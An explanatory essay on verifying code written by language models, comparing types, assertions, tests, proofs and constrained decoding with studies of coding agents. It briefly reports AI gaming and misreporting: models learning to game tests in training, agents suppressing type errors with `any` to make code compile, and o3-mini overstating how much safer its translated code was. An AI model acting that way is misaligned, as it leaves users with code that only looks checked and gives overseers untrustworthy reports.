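# Correct-by-construction programming versus testing for code written by language models: what types, assertions, tests and proofs guarantee

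## What it means to check a program, and how a language model writes one

Program verification, in the broad sense, means finding out whether a program does what its users need. Programmers can write an argument for the program's correctness alongside the code, have a compiler check the code before it runs, add assertions that halt the program when something has gone wrong, run tests on chosen inputs, or compare its output with that of a trusted older program. People developed these methods for human programmers, and the question is what each one guarantees when a language model writes the code, perhaps a model trained to pass such checks.

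One argument holds that language models do better with local, checkable goals than with global ones, because they write in small steps and need feedback on those steps. If the model has a type for every expression, conditions that must hold when a function starts and ends, and a unit test for each small behaviour, every failure shows which part of the code needs work. If the goal is instead to match the output of a reference program, a mismatch shows only that there is a mistake somewhere.

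Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, wants the automatic checks that coding agents use to be fast, deterministic and "local", with output that is easy to interpret. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes the success of code generation partly to "locally verifiable semantics, and dense failure signals". In other words, one can check the meaning of small pieces of code separately, and mistakes show up often.

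### Three wrong sorters

The running example is sorting a list of integers. Given `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, a correct program returns `[1, 2, 3, 3]`. These three Python functions are all wrong.

```python
def empty_sorter(xs):    return []
def identity_sorter(xs): return xs
def dedup_sorter(xs):    return sorted(set(xs))
```

The empty sorter always returns the empty list, so it is right only when the input is empty. The identity sorter returns its input unchanged, so it is right on any list already in order. The deduplicating sorter does sort, but it turns the list into a set, which discards repeats, so the example comes out as `[1, 2, 3]`. It is right on every list without repeats, which is a large class, and it is the only one of the three that somebody might plausibly write by accident.

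These sorters are wrong because they violate the specification, a statement of what a program must do that is precise enough to judge the program against. For sorting, the specification has two clauses. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the integers of the input, each as often as it occurs there. The identity sorter breaks the ordering clause. The empty and deduplicating sorters break the clause about contents, which is easy to leave out of a specification because the word "sort" already implies it.

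Specialists, too, can leave part of a specification implicit. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, describe FIND, a program that the British computer scientist Tony Hoare proved correct in 1971. It rearranges an array A so that every element before position f is at most A[f] and every element after it is at least A[f]. An array of zeros also satisfies these inequalities. Only the word "rearranges" rules it out, so a check that evaluated only the inequalities would accept a program that set every element to zero.

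### Oracles, and two ways a check can err

An oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program or one of its outputs is acceptable. A script that calls a sorting function on `[3, 1, 3, 2]` and compares the result with `[1, 2, 3, 3]` is an oracle, and so are type checkers and proof checkers.

A local check concerns one part of a program, and its failure points to that part. For example, a compiler might report that line 12 passes a string to a function that takes an integer. A global check concerns the behaviour of the whole program. If an accounting system's yearly report differs from a stored one, the difference does not identify the faulty part. The same test of a sorter can be local, if the sorter is one function in a large system, or global, if the sorter is the entire program.

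Turing (1949) explained this distinction with a sum in *Checking a large routine*, a talk for the inauguration of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. His example, which Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?*, adds 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768 to get 26104. Anyone who has only these numbers must check the whole sum "at one sitting, because of the carries". If the total of each column is also written down, one can check each column separately, for example by confirming that the hundreds digits give 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29. One must still do a small addition to check that the column totals give the answer. Turing wanted programmers to supply assertions like these column totals for their code, so that the correctness of the whole program would follow from them.

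A sound check accepts no program that lacks the property being checked, and a complete check rejects no program that has it. For the property "never divides by zero", a check that rejects every program containing a division sign is sound (in a language with no other way to divide) but badly incomplete, since most divisions are harmless. A check that runs the program once and accepts it if no division by zero occurs is complete, since a program with the property always passes, but it is unsound. Apart from trivial cases, no algorithm that always gives a verdict can be both sound and complete for a property of what a program computes. Soundness is also relative to the property, so a sound check for "the output is in ascending order" can accept a sorter that always returns an empty list, because an empty list counts as ordered.

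### Developing the program and its proof together

Hoare gave Turing's assertions a notation and a set of rules in 1969. The notation, in its modern form, is the Hoare triple:

`{P} S {Q}`

Here S is a piece of program, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when S starts, then Q is true when S finishes. For the sorting task, with the input in `xs` and the result in `ys`, it means that if S starts with any list of integers in `xs`, then when S finishes, `ys` holds the integers that `xs` held at the start, in ascending order.

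Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* gives the example of a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all numbers nonnegative integers. The program sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds at the start because x = x + y·0. Each pass preserves it because r decreases by y and y·q increases by y. When the loop ends, y ≤ r is false, so r is smaller than y. Combined with the invariant, this means that q is the quotient and r is the remainder, and the same proof covers every x and y.

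For y = 0, however, the loop never ends. The triple is still true, because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare called the property he had proved necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and pointed out that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops. Some later writers include termination in the meaning of the triple. Kodetzki, Bordis and colleagues, in *Towards AI-assisted Correctness-by-Construction Software Development*, read it as a guarantee that S will terminate and that Q will then hold. A program that loops forever therefore satisfies the sorting specification on Hoare's reading but not on theirs.

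Hoare's rule for putting two pieces of a program in sequence plays the same role as the last addition in Turing's sum. If `{P} S1 {R}` and `{R} S2 {Q}` both hold, then so does `{P} S1; S2 {Q}`. One can check each piece separately, as long as both use the same middle condition `R`.

In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how much reasoning such splitting saves. His example is a program of N if-statements in a row, each with two branches. Establishing what each if-statement achieves and then reasoning about the sequence takes 3N steps, while following every route through the program separately takes N·2^N. For ten if-statements, that is 30 steps against 10,240.

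In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Dijkstra also argued that a programmer should "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand", because proving a program after writing it only adds to the burden. The programmer should first ask what a convincing proof would look like, then write a program to fit it. The phrase "correct by construction" comes from this approach. Each step of the writing keeps the program within its specification, so there are no violations of that specification to find afterwards.

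Kodetzki and colleagues illustrate a current form of the method with a program that searches an array for a value x known to be in it. The developer starts with a triple made up of a precondition (x is in the array), a blank where the program will go, and a postcondition (position k holds x). A rule splits the blank into two, with a condition between them. The first blank becomes "set k to the last position", and the second becomes a loop that moves k leftwards, with the invariant that x does not occur to the right of k. Each rule has side conditions, which a theorem prover can check as soon as the developer applies the rule, while the rest of the program is still blank.

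Whether this is worth the effort is less clear than Dijkstra suggested. He claimed in 1971, in a passage that *Correct by construction* (2018) quotes, that developing a program and its proof together would take less effort than writing the program alone. Kodetzki and colleagues report user studies in which the step-by-step method made verification easier than proving a finished program, but they concede that it takes more effort than ordinary software engineering and requires expertise in formal methods. Dijkstra's own trials were on small programs, and he admitted he had no experimental evidence for large ones.

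### Testing

Most programmers have always relied on testing. In 1969 Hoare described the usual practice as trying a program on particular cases, changing it when the results are wrong, and believing it will always work after a reasonably wide variety of successes. He said this often took more than half of a project's time.

Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that "program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." His example was a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that one has to look inside the mechanism and reason from its structure. McCarthy's *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985) likens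 trying examples to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers.

The remark is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them. For example, there are only 341 lists of at most four numbers drawn from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a deterministic sorter that handles every one correctly has no bug on those lists. These tests don't establish that it handles lists of five numbers correctly.

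A level of confidence that is excellent for one function may be poor for a whole system, because each added component is another possible source of error. Dijkstra estimated that if a program has N components, each with probability p of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is about p^N. With a thousand components at 99.9 percent each, that comes to 37 percent, assuming the errors are independent, which they rarely are.

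In *Retrospective*, written forty years after his 1969 article, Hoare (2009) said his "basic mistake" had been to set proof up in opposition to testing, when the two support each other as evidence. He had expected tests to become less effective as programs grew, and had missed that they work because "they test the programmer, not the program". Rigorous testing, he argued, drives careless programmers out of the profession, and the judgement of those who remain makes software mostly correct. If he is right, much of the value of a passed test comes from facts about the human who wrote the code, and it is not obvious how much of that value carries over when a language model writes it.

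### How a language model writes code

A language model produces text in tokens, short chunks of characters that it handles as numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually by random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole program is the product of the steps:

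P(program | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) · p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The specification enters this formula only through the prompt and what the model has learned. No step checks the partial program against the specification unless the developer adds constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would make a valid program impossible. Suppose the model has just written `return sorted(` and gives `xs` a probability of 0.95 and `set` a probability of 0.04. Then about one run in 25 continues with `set` and is likely to produce the sorter that removes duplicates.

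Spiess (2025) notes in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that models typically output the code that is most probable given what they have learned. Spiess defines correctness separately, as adherence to a specification, but like most of the field measures adherence by running tests, so Dijkstra's objection applies to the measurement too.

Coding agents wrap this process in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's Codex. The model outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to run. The surrounding program carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model outputs a final answer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, when Claude Code is told to fix failing tests, it typically runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for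 the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

In this loop, the model predicts its next edit from text that includes the check's output, so the wording of a failure message can strongly affect that edit. "Expected `[1, 2, 3, 3]`, got `[1, 2, 3]`" points to the bug in the deduplicating sorter, which drops repeated elements, while "output differs" gives no hint of the cause. Regehr likewise argues that a compiler warning is easier to act on when it gives the column as well as the line, and that a verification tool should return a concrete counterexample instead of only reporting failure.

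Developers also use tests to train many models. In reinforcement learning on code, they have the model generate many solutions to a task, run a test suite on each, and adjust the model to make solutions like the ones that passed more probable. This resembles the selection that Hoare saw among human programmers, but it directly reinforces whatever produces a pass, and some models learn to game the tests. Training can also reward incorrect code when the model isn't gaming the tests. If no list in the test suite contains a repeated number, the sorter that removes duplicates earns the same reward as a correct one.

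## What static types and other compile-time checks guarantee

A type checker performs a static check, which means it analyzes a program's text before the program runs. It needs no test inputs, so its result doesn't depend on whether somebody thought to test a list with repeated elements. A type describes a set of values, such as the integers or the lists of integers, and the operations that make sense on them. The checker works out a type for every expression and rejects the program if an operation might receive a value of the wrong type.

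For example, a Python list has a `sort` method that rearranges the list in place and returns the empty value `None`, which is easy to forget:

```python
def none_sorter(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return xs.sort()
```

Python runs this function without an error and returns `None` to the caller. The type checker mypy rejects it without needing a test input. It reports the mistake on the second line, because the first line declares that the function returns a list of integers.

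### Type soundness

A type system is sound if no program it accepts can ever apply an operation to a value of the wrong type, whatever the input. Proofs of soundness usually treat execution as a series of small steps that simplify an expression. For instance, `1 + length([3, 1])` becomes `1 + 2`, which becomes `3`. An expression like `1 + "a"` is stuck in a language that can't add text to numbers: it isn't a finished value, yet no rule for taking a step applies to it. To show that accepted programs never get stuck, one proves two theorems about the language:

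- Progress: a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step.
- Preservation: when a well-typed expression takes a step, the result is well typed too, and has the same type.

Progress guarantees that a well-typed program isn't stuck at the start. Preservation guarantees that it is still well typed after one step, so progress applies again, and this continues for as long as the program runs. The argument doesn't depend on a particular input, so it covers lists of five or five million numbers as well as the shorter ones that a tester could try exhaustively.

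Both theorems also hold for a program that loops forever, since it can always take another step. They allow some crashes too. Language designers decide which failures count as getting stuck, and most treat division by zero or reading past the end of a list as a defined outcome in which the program stops with an error. The theorems guarantee only the type of the result. A tax program that returns the wrong integer is still well typed, and so is a login system that stores passwords unencrypted, because encrypted and unencrypted passwords are both strings.

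Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, separates universal properties, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Ordinary type systems deal with universal properties. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026), one of the designers of the Rust language, adapts Dijkstra's remark about testing to say that type systems can show "the absence of bugs, but not the presence of correctness". He was partly responding to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had called Rust perfect for agents because code that compiles is more or less correct. Matsakis sees some truth in that, but he also describes agents that misunderstand the logic he wanted and write code that passes his first few tests, then fails the next one in a way he could not have imagined.

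### A type that only a correct sorter has

If a programmer annotates the empty, identity and deduplicating sorters as functions from lists of integers to lists of integers, a type checker correctly accepts all three, because each returns a list of integers. TypeScript's checker also accepts `[10, 9, 1].sort()`, which returns `[1, 10, 9]` because JavaScript's built-in sort compares elements as text by default.

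Richer types can reject these programs. A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. For example, a sorter's result might have the type "list of integers `ys` such that `ys` is ascending". The checker turns the condition into a formula and passes it to an automatic solver, which tries to prove that it holds for every input. How many wrong sorters this catches depends on the condition. The table also includes a program that returns as many zeros as the input has elements, the same trick that satisfied Hoare's inequalities for FIND.

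| Type of the result | Empty | Identity | Deduplicating | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of integers | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| … in ascending order | accepted | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| … in ascending order, as long as the input | rejected | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| … in ascending order, with each integer as often as in the input | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

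The last row is the full specification of sorting, written as a type.

Dependent types can mention any value in the program. In a language such as Lean, a sorting function can return a list together with a proof that the list is ascending and is a rearrangement of the input. If the proof is missing or wrong, the program doesn't compile. Progress and preservation don't guarantee that such a function terminates, but Lean normally requires a proof that it does.

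These types take work to use, because the author has to define "ascending" and "as often as in the input" precisely and then help the checker with the proof. Insertion sort, for example, puts the elements one by one into a list that is already in order. Its proof needs one lemma showing that inserting a number into an ascending list gives an ascending list, another showing that the insertion adds that number and changes nothing else, and an induction over the whole input. The proof is often longer than the program. With refinement types, the solver proves much of this automatically, but it sometimes fails on correct programs, and then the author must add hints. Library functions need precise types too, since if the type of `sorted(xs)` specifies only that it is a list, the checker can prove nothing else about it.

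### TypeScript, Rust and Python

Most generated code is in languages with much weaker guarantees than Lean's. TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, is unsound by design. Its designers listed a provably correct type system as a non-goal and aimed to balance correctness and productivity. The following program compiles even under the compiler's strict settings.

```typescript
const nums: number[] = [3, 1, 2];
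const mixed: (number | string)[] = nums;
mixed.push("four");
nums.map(n => n.toFixed(1));   // crashes
```

The second line gives the list of numbers another name, `mixed`, whose type also allows strings. That would be harmless if the program only read from `mixed`, but the third line adds a string to the same list. TypeScript's compiler removes all types before the program runs, so nothing checks the list when the string is added. The program crashes on the fourth line, which calls a number-formatting method on "four", even though that line is correct for a list of numbers.

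Rust's compiler also keeps track of which code may use each piece of memory. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. A reference must not outlive the value, and at any moment a value may have either several references that can only read it or a single one that can change it. The compiler therefore rejects this program:

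```rust
let xs = vec![3, 1, 2];
let first = &xs[0];
drop(xs);                // frees the list
println!("{first}");     // would read freed memory
```

The equivalent program in C compiles and may print anything. The borrowing rules also prevent data races, in which two threads use the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one writes to it. Ownership also helps manage resources other than memory. Matsakis mentions that Rust programmers never have to close a network connection by hand, because it closes when its owner goes out of scope.

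These guarantees apply to safe code, which is code without `unsafe` blocks. According to *Kani* (Zech, 2026), which presents a verification tool for Rust, the compiler does not establish whether unsafe operations are sound, whether the program computes the right result, or whether it panics (stops with an error while running).

Ownership does rule out one of the wrong sorters. A Rust function with the signature `fn sort<T: Ord>(xs: Vec<T>) -> Vec<T>` must work for lists of any type `T` whose values have an order. It can't return zeros, because `T` might not be a numeric type. It can't repeat an element either, because the signature doesn't require values of type `T` to be copyable. So in safe code, the output can contain only elements of the input, each no more often than it occurred there. The function can still lose elements or leave them in the wrong order, so versions of the other three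 wrong sorters fit the signature.

Python's type annotations are optional, and its interpreter doesn't enforce them. Separate tools such as mypy check them, but by default mypy skips the bodies of functions that have no annotations. This mixture of typed and untyped code, known as gradual typing, relies on a type that the checker treats as compatible with every other type, called `Any` in Python and `any` in TypeScript. A clean mypy report therefore means little until one knows how much of the project has annotations and how many of those are `Any`.

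Annotations can also go out of date. *Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (2026) reports that corrections for 25 outdated annotations were sent to the projects, whose developers merged 72 percent of them directly. A developer of the library Sktime explained that they had added support for lists of strings and forgotten to update the annotation. A coding agent that reads such a file takes the false annotation into its prompt.

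### What escape hatches do to each guarantee

An escape hatch turns off a check in one part of the code, but it can affect code far outside that part. In TypeScript, a value of type `any` can move into precisely typed code without a compiler error, sometimes even when the programmer never wrote `any`. For example, the compiler accepts `const ys: number[] = JSON.parse(text)` without checking that the annotation is correct, because the library function `JSON.parse` returns `any`. If the text holds a list of strings, the program may go wrong much later, in a file that contains no escape hatch. Casts (`x as number[]`) and non-null assertions (`x!`, which tells the compiler that `x` is not missing) have the same effect.

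*From Logic to Toolchains* (2026) classifies 633 bug-related commits, issues and pull requests from 16 TypeScript projects. Its examples of type errors include `as any` casts. It has a separate category for crashes such as calling a method on a missing value.

Escape hatches such as `Any` also distort measurements. One can score a tool that adds type annotations to Python code by how few errors the type checker then reports, but annotating everything as `Any` would suppress nearly all of them. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026), which tests such a tool, therefore also counts how often each method uses a bare `Any`.

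An `unsafe` block in Rust leaves the ordinary checks on but permits extra operations, such as following a raw pointer, that the compiler can't check, so the programmer must make sure they are valid. These blocks are easy to find with a text search, which helps reviewers, but a mistake inside one can break the guarantee for safe code elsewhere. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI-powered scanner to find several such mistakes in the library that almost every Rust program uses. The faulty code relied on other code not panicking, on users' implementations being correct, or on the underlying operating system. A sorting routine would make the second mistake if it corrupted memory when the caller's comparison function gave inconsistent answers.

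Developers can use escape hatches in a disciplined way. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a system of agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. When an agent can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it suppresses the error with a comment that either flags a real bug for human review or gives the reason valid code can't be typed as it stands. In the first two of its three phases, the system also strips out the types after every edit and compares the resulting JavaScript with the original to catch any change in the program's behaviour immediately. This check needs no tests, and it works because TypeScript's types have no effect at runtime.

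### Soundness bugs in the Rust compiler

Even when a program and its libraries contain no escape hatches, the program still depends on the compiler to apply the rules correctly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) recounts that the researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is type-safe and treated each failure of the proof as a possible bug.

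Claude found several dozen type-safety problems. In one, a five-line program written entirely in safe Rust reads memory after freeing it. Roughly, the program borrows an element of a nested array and then frees that element while still computing an array index, and the compiler does not detect the conflict. Rust contributors traced the fault to a compiler build from April 2019. The issue was still open on 3 December 2026, as were about 178 similar soundness issues.

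In October, jsnell showed in another such report, *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, that a safe Rust program can put short-lived data into a structure declared to hold only long-lived data. Owen (2026) reports in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that the bug had existed for 11 years and that the Rust project says exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code.

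These bugs probably matter very little for everyday programs. Programmers have written a great deal of Rust since 2019, and people rarely hit by accident a fault that stayed hidden that long. The bugs matter more to anyone who runs code from an untrusted author because it compiles as safe Rust. Claude has now shown that a language model can find programs that trigger these bugs when asked, so it is less reassuring than it was that only malicious code would do so.

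Anthropic also tried the proof method on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Faisal reports that Claude found eight without help and all 21 when the researchers supplied the invariants that the code should satisfy. An invariant specifies the property to check, but in a test on known bugs it also gives a clue to where the bug is.

### Type errors and escape hatches in generated code

GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) cites an academic finding that 94 percent of compilation errors in model-written code were type-check failures. This figure excludes programs that compiled and then did the wrong thing, so it doesn't support the article's invitation to readers to imagine their projects with 94 percent of their failures gone. It does suggest that models seldom get the syntax wrong, so nearly all the feedback they get from a compiler concerns types.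 This is one reason some researchers have tried enforcing types during generation.

A model can also remove a type error by switching the check off, which `any` does in TypeScript. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by coding agents with 269 by humans. Pull requests are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, and all of these changed type-related TypeScript code. The agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, nine times the human average of 0.24. They also used more casts and non-null assertions. The agents varied a good deal, with Cursor adding about two and a half `any`s for each one it removed and GitHub Copilot removing more than it added.

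These are averages per pull request, not per line, so part of the gap may arise because agents make larger changes. Consistent with this, agents also used more kinds of advanced type features, between 5.5 and 6.7 per pull request against 2.7 for humans, and many of those features are good practice. But agents' changes would have to be far larger than humans' to explain a factor of nine. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put compiling ahead of long-term type soundness. That is plausible, but counts from finished changes can't show why an agent wrote `any`.

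The acceptance rates they report are poor evidence that reviewers let agents' type problems through more easily. Maintainers accepted 45.8 percent of the agents' pull requests and 25.3 percent of the humans', but they also rejected 42.6 percent of the agents' and only 2.6 percent of the humans'. The other 72 percent of the humans' pull requests were apparently undecided. Among pull requests that had a decision, maintainers accepted about 52 percent of the agents' and 91 percent of the humans'.

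Models seem to use Rust's escape hatch, the `unsafe` block, much less. *AdaTrans* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate C programs into Rust and then repairs the resulting errors. In each run, one of its validated programs (1.19 percent) contained an `unsafe` block, while the rule-based translator c2rust put 97.94 percent of its lines in such blocks. The paper attributes the low figure to its method of retrieving repair examples, but a plain language model without that method reached 1.05 percent, so the low figure is probably due to the model.

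These results don't show that models comply with Rust's checks more than TypeScript's. Translating a program from scratch is a different task from changing an existing project, where the surrounding code may already have loose types.

A model's own account of its escape hatches is unreliable. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) had several older models translate C to Rust and estimate how much safer the result was, then counted the remaining unsafe code using the Rust compiler and a script. OpenAI's o3-mini often overstated its improvements, even though it tended to insert a directive that forbids unsafe code. GPT-4-Turbo did much better on some programs, cutting the unsafe lines in the Unix tool `split` from 114 to 1. Escape hatches are easy to count in any of these languages, and a team can also use a compiler setting or a style checker to reject explicit ones.

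### Comparing agents on typed and untyped languages

The controlled comparisons so far mostly suggest that agents do worse in typed languages, at least on small tasks. One might expect the opposite if type errors give agents useful local feedback.

For *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (March 2026), Endoh had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, write a simplified version of the version-control program Git. The agent first built four commands from a written specification and then added four more, and its program had to pass a test script at each stage. Endoh repeated this 20 times in each of 13 languages, as well as in Python with mypy in strict mode and Ruby with the type checker Steep, for 600 runs in all.

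| Language | Static type check | Mean time, both phases (s) | Mean cost | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | no | 73 | $0.36 | 40/40 |
| Python | no | 75 | $0.38 | 40/40 |
| JavaScript | no | 81 | $0.39 | 40/40 |
| Go | yes | 102 | $0.50 | 40/40 |
| Rust | yes | 114 | $0.54 | 38/40 |
| Java | yes | 115 | $0.50 | 40/40 |
| Python with mypy | yes | 125 | $0.57 | 40/40 |
| OCaml | yes | 128 | $0.58 | 40/40 |
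| Perl | no | 130 | $0.55 | 40/40 |
| Scheme | no | 131 | $0.60 | 40/40 |
| TypeScript | yes | 133 | $0.62 | 40/40 |
| Lua | no | 144 | $0.58 | 40/40 |
| C | yes | 156 | $0.74 | 40/40 |
| Haskell | yes | 174 | $0.74 | 39/40 |
| Ruby with Steep | yes | 187 | $0.84 | 40/40 |

Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and asks readers to keep that bias in mind, concludes that dynamic languages are consistently faster. His results don't fully support this, since Perl, Scheme and Lua have no static types and were all slower than Go, Rust and Java. Models have also seen a great deal of Ruby, Python and JavaScript. Comparisons within one language are more informative. Adding mypy to Python raised the time by 68 percent and the cost by half, and adding Steep to Ruby more than doubled both. TypeScript took 64 percent longer than JavaScript.

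The experiment provides much less evidence about correctness. Only three runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell, and in one of the Rust failures the agent wrote that the tests were wrong. Three failures are too few to show that types make programs less correct, and because nearly every run passed, types had little room to improve the results. Endoh acknowledges that the untyped programs may contain type errors on paths that the tests never run, and that types may be worthwhile in larger projects. The main purpose of a sound type system is to catch errors on untested paths, so the experiment measures the overhead of types for an agent but not most of their benefit.

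Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, ran five models on 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, again with all the tests visible to the agent. The success rate hardly depended on the language, except that Google's small Gemma 4 model did much worse in OCaml. But on the same problem, the agents produced between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, depending on the model.

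Static types can't fully explain the extra tokens, because Java has them too. Gemma used no more tokens in Java than in Python, within statistical error, while Qwen and GLM used 21 and 34 percent more, well below their increases for OCaml. Wu and colleagues point to training data. One large public collection of code has around 200 gigabytes each of Java and Python, but only 12 of Rust and even less of OCaml.

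Gemma's trouble with OCaml also bears on the argument for local feedback, because the compiler's errors pointed to particular places in the code but did not help the model until it could interpret them. When it was stuck, 92 percent of its failed attempts did not compile, so its algorithms were rarely tested. On one problem it failed 14 times in a row, and towards the end it alternated between exact copies of two earlier attempts. It then identified the type error, and the same algorithm compiled and passed every test.

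Experience outside benchmarks is mixed. Ronacher (2025), a programmer who likes strong type systems, found that agents do well when they write TypeScript, but he couldn't tell whether they do better than in plain JavaScript. He also saw no meaningful benefit from giving them live type information from an editor's language server. Engineers at Meta wrote twice as much Rust in the first part of 2026 as in the previous nine years combined, according to a colleague whom Matsakis quotes. Matsakis attributes part of Rust's popularity to speed and to agents making it easy to try a new language, so this is weak evidence that the types help.

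The best evidence in favour of types comes from a company codebase that mixes Python and TypeScript. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) studied it as its developers switched from a cloud model to a GLM model on their own machines. After the switch, the share of commits that were fixes rose from 48.4 to 86.8 percent in the Python code, but only from 41.7 to 63.3 percent in the TypeScript code. The paper's explanation is that the TypeScript compiler caught many of the local model's wrong assumptions about interfaces while the agent was still working, whereas in Python they showed up later, in tests or at run time, and took a separate commit to fix. However, this is a single codebase, its Python and TypeScript parts do different jobs, and the gap between the two languages was not statistically significant in either period.

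## Generating only programs that pass the check

In all of these comparisons, the model wrote code first and a compiler then checked it. Developers can also run the check while the model generates the code, so that it cannot finish a program that the check would reject. Constrained decoding checks every token, while refinement checks every step from a specification to a program. Refinement is Dijkstra's method, with a language model making some of the programmer's choices.

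### Checking half a program

Constrained decoding changes how the software around the model picks the next token. In the version that Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) use in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, it works like this:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software draws one token according to those probabilities.
3. A checker decides whether the program so far, with this token added, could still grow into a valid program.
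4. If it could, the software adds the token and goes back to step 1. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero, scales up the others so that they sum to one again, and goes back to step 2.

The check is stricter for the token that ends the program, which the software accepts only if the program is already valid.

The question in step 3 has an exact form. If L is the set of valid programs, its prefix language is

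Lᵖ = {s : there is some s' such that ss' is in L}

where ss' is the text s followed by the text s'. The empty text is in Lᵖ, and the loop adds a token only if the result is still in Lᵖ. The unfinished program therefore never leaves Lᵖ, and a finished program is always in L. The loop can't get stuck either. If s can grow into a valid program, then some next character must be acceptable, and the vocabulary contains the common characters as single tokens.

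An ordinary type checker can't do step 3, because it decides whether a text is in L, and an unfinished program almost never is. If a program breaks off after `parseInt(num`, the checker reports a missing parenthesis, as it would for any program that breaks off inside a function call. It also can't tell which errors the model could still fix by writing more. For example, passing the number `num` to `parseInt`, which needs a string, is a type error unless the next few characters turn the number into a string.

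The only guarantee is that the program belongs to L. A model constrained to well-typed Python, for example, could still write the deduplicating sorter.

### Searching for an expression of the right type

Earlier tools mostly enforced a language's grammar, which is easier to check on half a program but rules out few mistakes. The finding that GitHub quoted, that nearly all compilation errors in generated code concern types, comes from Mündler and colleagues, so their method enforces types as well, for a large part of TypeScript. This is their example of an unfinished program:

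```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) &&
    parseInt(num
```

| Next text | Grammar only | Grammar and types | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejected | rejected | the parenthesis is still open |
| `ber` | accepted | rejected | nothing called `number` exists |
| `()` | accepted | rejected | `num` is a number, so the program can't call it |
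| `, 10)` | accepted | rejected | `parseInt` needs a string |
| `.toString()` | accepted | accepted | none |

Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` and the program didn't compile. With type constraints, it wrote `.toString()`.

The checker is a prefix automaton, which reads the program one character at a time and keeps a set of possible states. Each state records what kind of expression or statement the program is in the middle of, which variables exist and their types, and the type the current expression must end up with. By design, every state the automaton can reach can still lead to a complete, well-typed program, so in step 3 the software rejects a token only if no state is left after reading it.

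The hard part is determining whether an unfinished expression can still reach the type it needs. The checker searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From `number`, accessing the member `toString` leads to the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function leads to `string`, which `parseInt` requires, so the checker allows `.toString()`. The search marks each type it has visited to avoid loops, but it could still go on forever by building ever more complicated types, because every function in TypeScript has a member `valueOf`, which is itself a function that returns the original one. To make sure the search stops, the checker doesn't explore types that look too complex.

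This makes the checker sound but incomplete. It also requires type annotations in some places where TypeScript doesn't, and it doesn't support some features, such as user-defined types and calls to functions defined later in the program.

### Two studies with opposite results

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote functions from a description, type constraints removed 75 percent of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56 percent on MBPP. Perfect syntax constraints would have removed 9 percent on HumanEval and 5 percent on MBPP.

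The number of correct programs rose far less than the number that compiled. Averaged over the models, the share of programs that passed the tests rose by 3.5 to 5.5 percent in relative terms, both for writing functions and for translating them from Python. The strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, went from 79.6 to 81.8 percent on HumanEval. When the models repaired programs that didn't compile, the average relative gain was 37 percent, but the weaker models started from low pass rates. Gemma 2 2B, for example, went from 11.6 to 20.9 percent on HumanEval.

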